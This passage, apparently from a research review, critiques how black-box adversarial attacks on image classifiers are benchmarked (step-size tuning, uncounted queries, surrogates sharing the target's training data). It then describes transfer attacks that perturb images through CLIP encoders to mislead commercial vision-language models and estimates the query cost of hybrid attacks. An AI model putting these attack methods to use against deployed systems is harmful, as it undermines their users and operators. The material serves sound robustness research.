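SimBA with ODS directions, which are random mixes of class-score gradients, takes steps of length 0.2 by default. When Lord and colleagues raised the step length to 2.0, its median query count on VGG-16 fell from 117 to 15, and its success rate rose slightly. GFCS needed a median of 6 queries, so changing this one setting reduced its advantage from a factor of about 20 to 2.5.

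P-RGF improved in the same way when it used the default settings of ODS-RGF, the version of RGF that uses ODS directions. Its median query count on VGG-16 fell from 128 to 48, compared with 44 for ODS-RGF. On ResNet-50, it fell from 62 to 16, below ODS-RGF's 33.

Lord and colleagues chose their attack's step length by testing several values on separate images but on the same three target models. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a real attacker would have to use queries to do it. Ma and colleagues likewise chose SWITCH's step size by its experimental performance and ran the competing attacks with default parameters. A fairer comparison would give every attack the same number of tuning queries, on models other than the final targets.

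Small details of the code can have similar effects. Lord and colleagues found that some published attacks used surrogates built for 224 × 224 images against an Inception-v3 target that takes 299 × 299 images, without resizing the images. The programs ran, but the surrogates received every object at the wrong scale. Other comparisons ran SimBA without a perturbation limit, then counted an attack as a failure if its perturbation exceeded one. Lord and colleagues corrected both problems for all the attacks they tested.

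Comparisons can also undercount queries for methods that learn from one image to the next. In the same comparison, LeBA, which retrains its surrogate from query results, had a median of 8 queries on VGG-16. This median excludes the queries LeBA used to train on 1,000 other images beforehand. Excluding them is fair for an attacker with thousands of images to alter, but not for one with a single image.

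### Surrogates that have seen the target's training data

Most experiments give the attacker surrogates trained on the same data as the target. For example, in their CIFAR-10 test, Lord and colleagues used a ResNet-20 as the surrogate for a ResNet-110 from the same public collection. Every attack in that test succeeded well within the query limit, so the results are weak evidence of which attacks would work against a harder target.

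Training surrogates on the same data as the target can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Without dropout, Yan and colleagues' attack needed almost nine times as many queries on average when its surrogates were trained on 2,000 images instead of the target's own training set. The smaller training set also made the surrogates worse classifiers, so shared data doesn't explain the whole difference.

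Zimmer and Karame varied the target's training data. They attacked groups of seven networks that vote together. The group classified none of the transferred adversarial examples correctly when every network had trained on the full dataset, but 63% when each had trained on a separate seventh of it. The group trained on separate data was also less accurate on unaltered images (86% compared with 96%), and its members differed more from one another, so again several things changed at once. A cleaner test would train the target and surrogates on separate halves of a dataset, then repeat the attack with surrogates trained on the target's half.

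Grouping attacks by the access they assume can still hide the advantage of having a surrogate. Mahmood and Rathbun group attacks this way in their survey, where they also complain that new attack papers often don't compare their results with other leading methods. They class both P-RGF and Square Attack as score-based attacks, which they describe as needing no knowledge of the dataset. That is true of Square Attack, but P-RGF also needs a surrogate, and its results depend on how well the surrogate matches the target. A fair table would list any surrogate and its training data alongside the number of queries.

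### Models that describe images

Vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini take an image and answer in words. Outsiders don't know what images the commercial models were trained on or how those models process images, so an attacker can't simply pick a similar surrogate from a public library. Transfer attacks have still had encouraging results.

Yuan and colleagues tested 15 of these models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They altered an image so that three open CLIP encoders, networks that turn images into lists of features, would represent it similarly to a second image. The attack ran for 300 iterations and changed each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels. It did better than earlier transfer attacks on every closed commercial model and on five of the six open ones.

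The target model described both the altered image and the image it was meant to resemble, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score above 0.5 counted as a success, which is a different criterion from changing a classifier's label. An altered image could succeed without producing the exact description the attacker wanted, as long as the meaning was close enough.

It is also a pure transfer attack. It adapts the weights of the three encoders as it runs, but without using the target's outputs. Yuan and colleagues query the target only to judge the finished image. Their results show that surrogate directions can carry over to models whose design and training data the attacker doesn't know, but they don't show whether queries could correct those directions when they fail.

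Adding queries would be harder than with a classifier. The attacker gets a sentence instead of class scores and has to turn it into a number, for example by scoring its similarity to the desired description. Many small changes to the image would leave the description the same, and asking twice about the same image can produce different wording. Suppose the similarity score varies by about 0.1 between answers and a good step raises it by 0.05. The attacker would need about 32 answers for each of the two images, before and after the step, to distinguish that improvement from chance at two standard errors. Checking one step would therefore take about 64 queries.

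Methods that compare a few finished images should cope better with this than methods that estimate gradients. BASES, by Cai and colleagues, queries the target to adjust the weights of its surrogates, and with these encoders it would have only three weights to search. Its success against Google Cloud Vision shows that a hybrid attack can work on a commercial image service whose architecture and training data the attacker doesn't know. But that service returned labels, and the attack was untargeted.

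The closest hybrid result on a vision-language model is the label-only attack of Ma, Xu and colleagues on CLIP, where surrogates greatly raised the success rate. But CLIP was classifying images into 1,000 fixed classes, not writing descriptions. To test whether guidance from queries helps with free text, one could compare a hybrid with a transfer attack that makes several different images and keeps the best one, giving both the same number of queries. Otherwise, the hybrid might look better only because it had more attempts.
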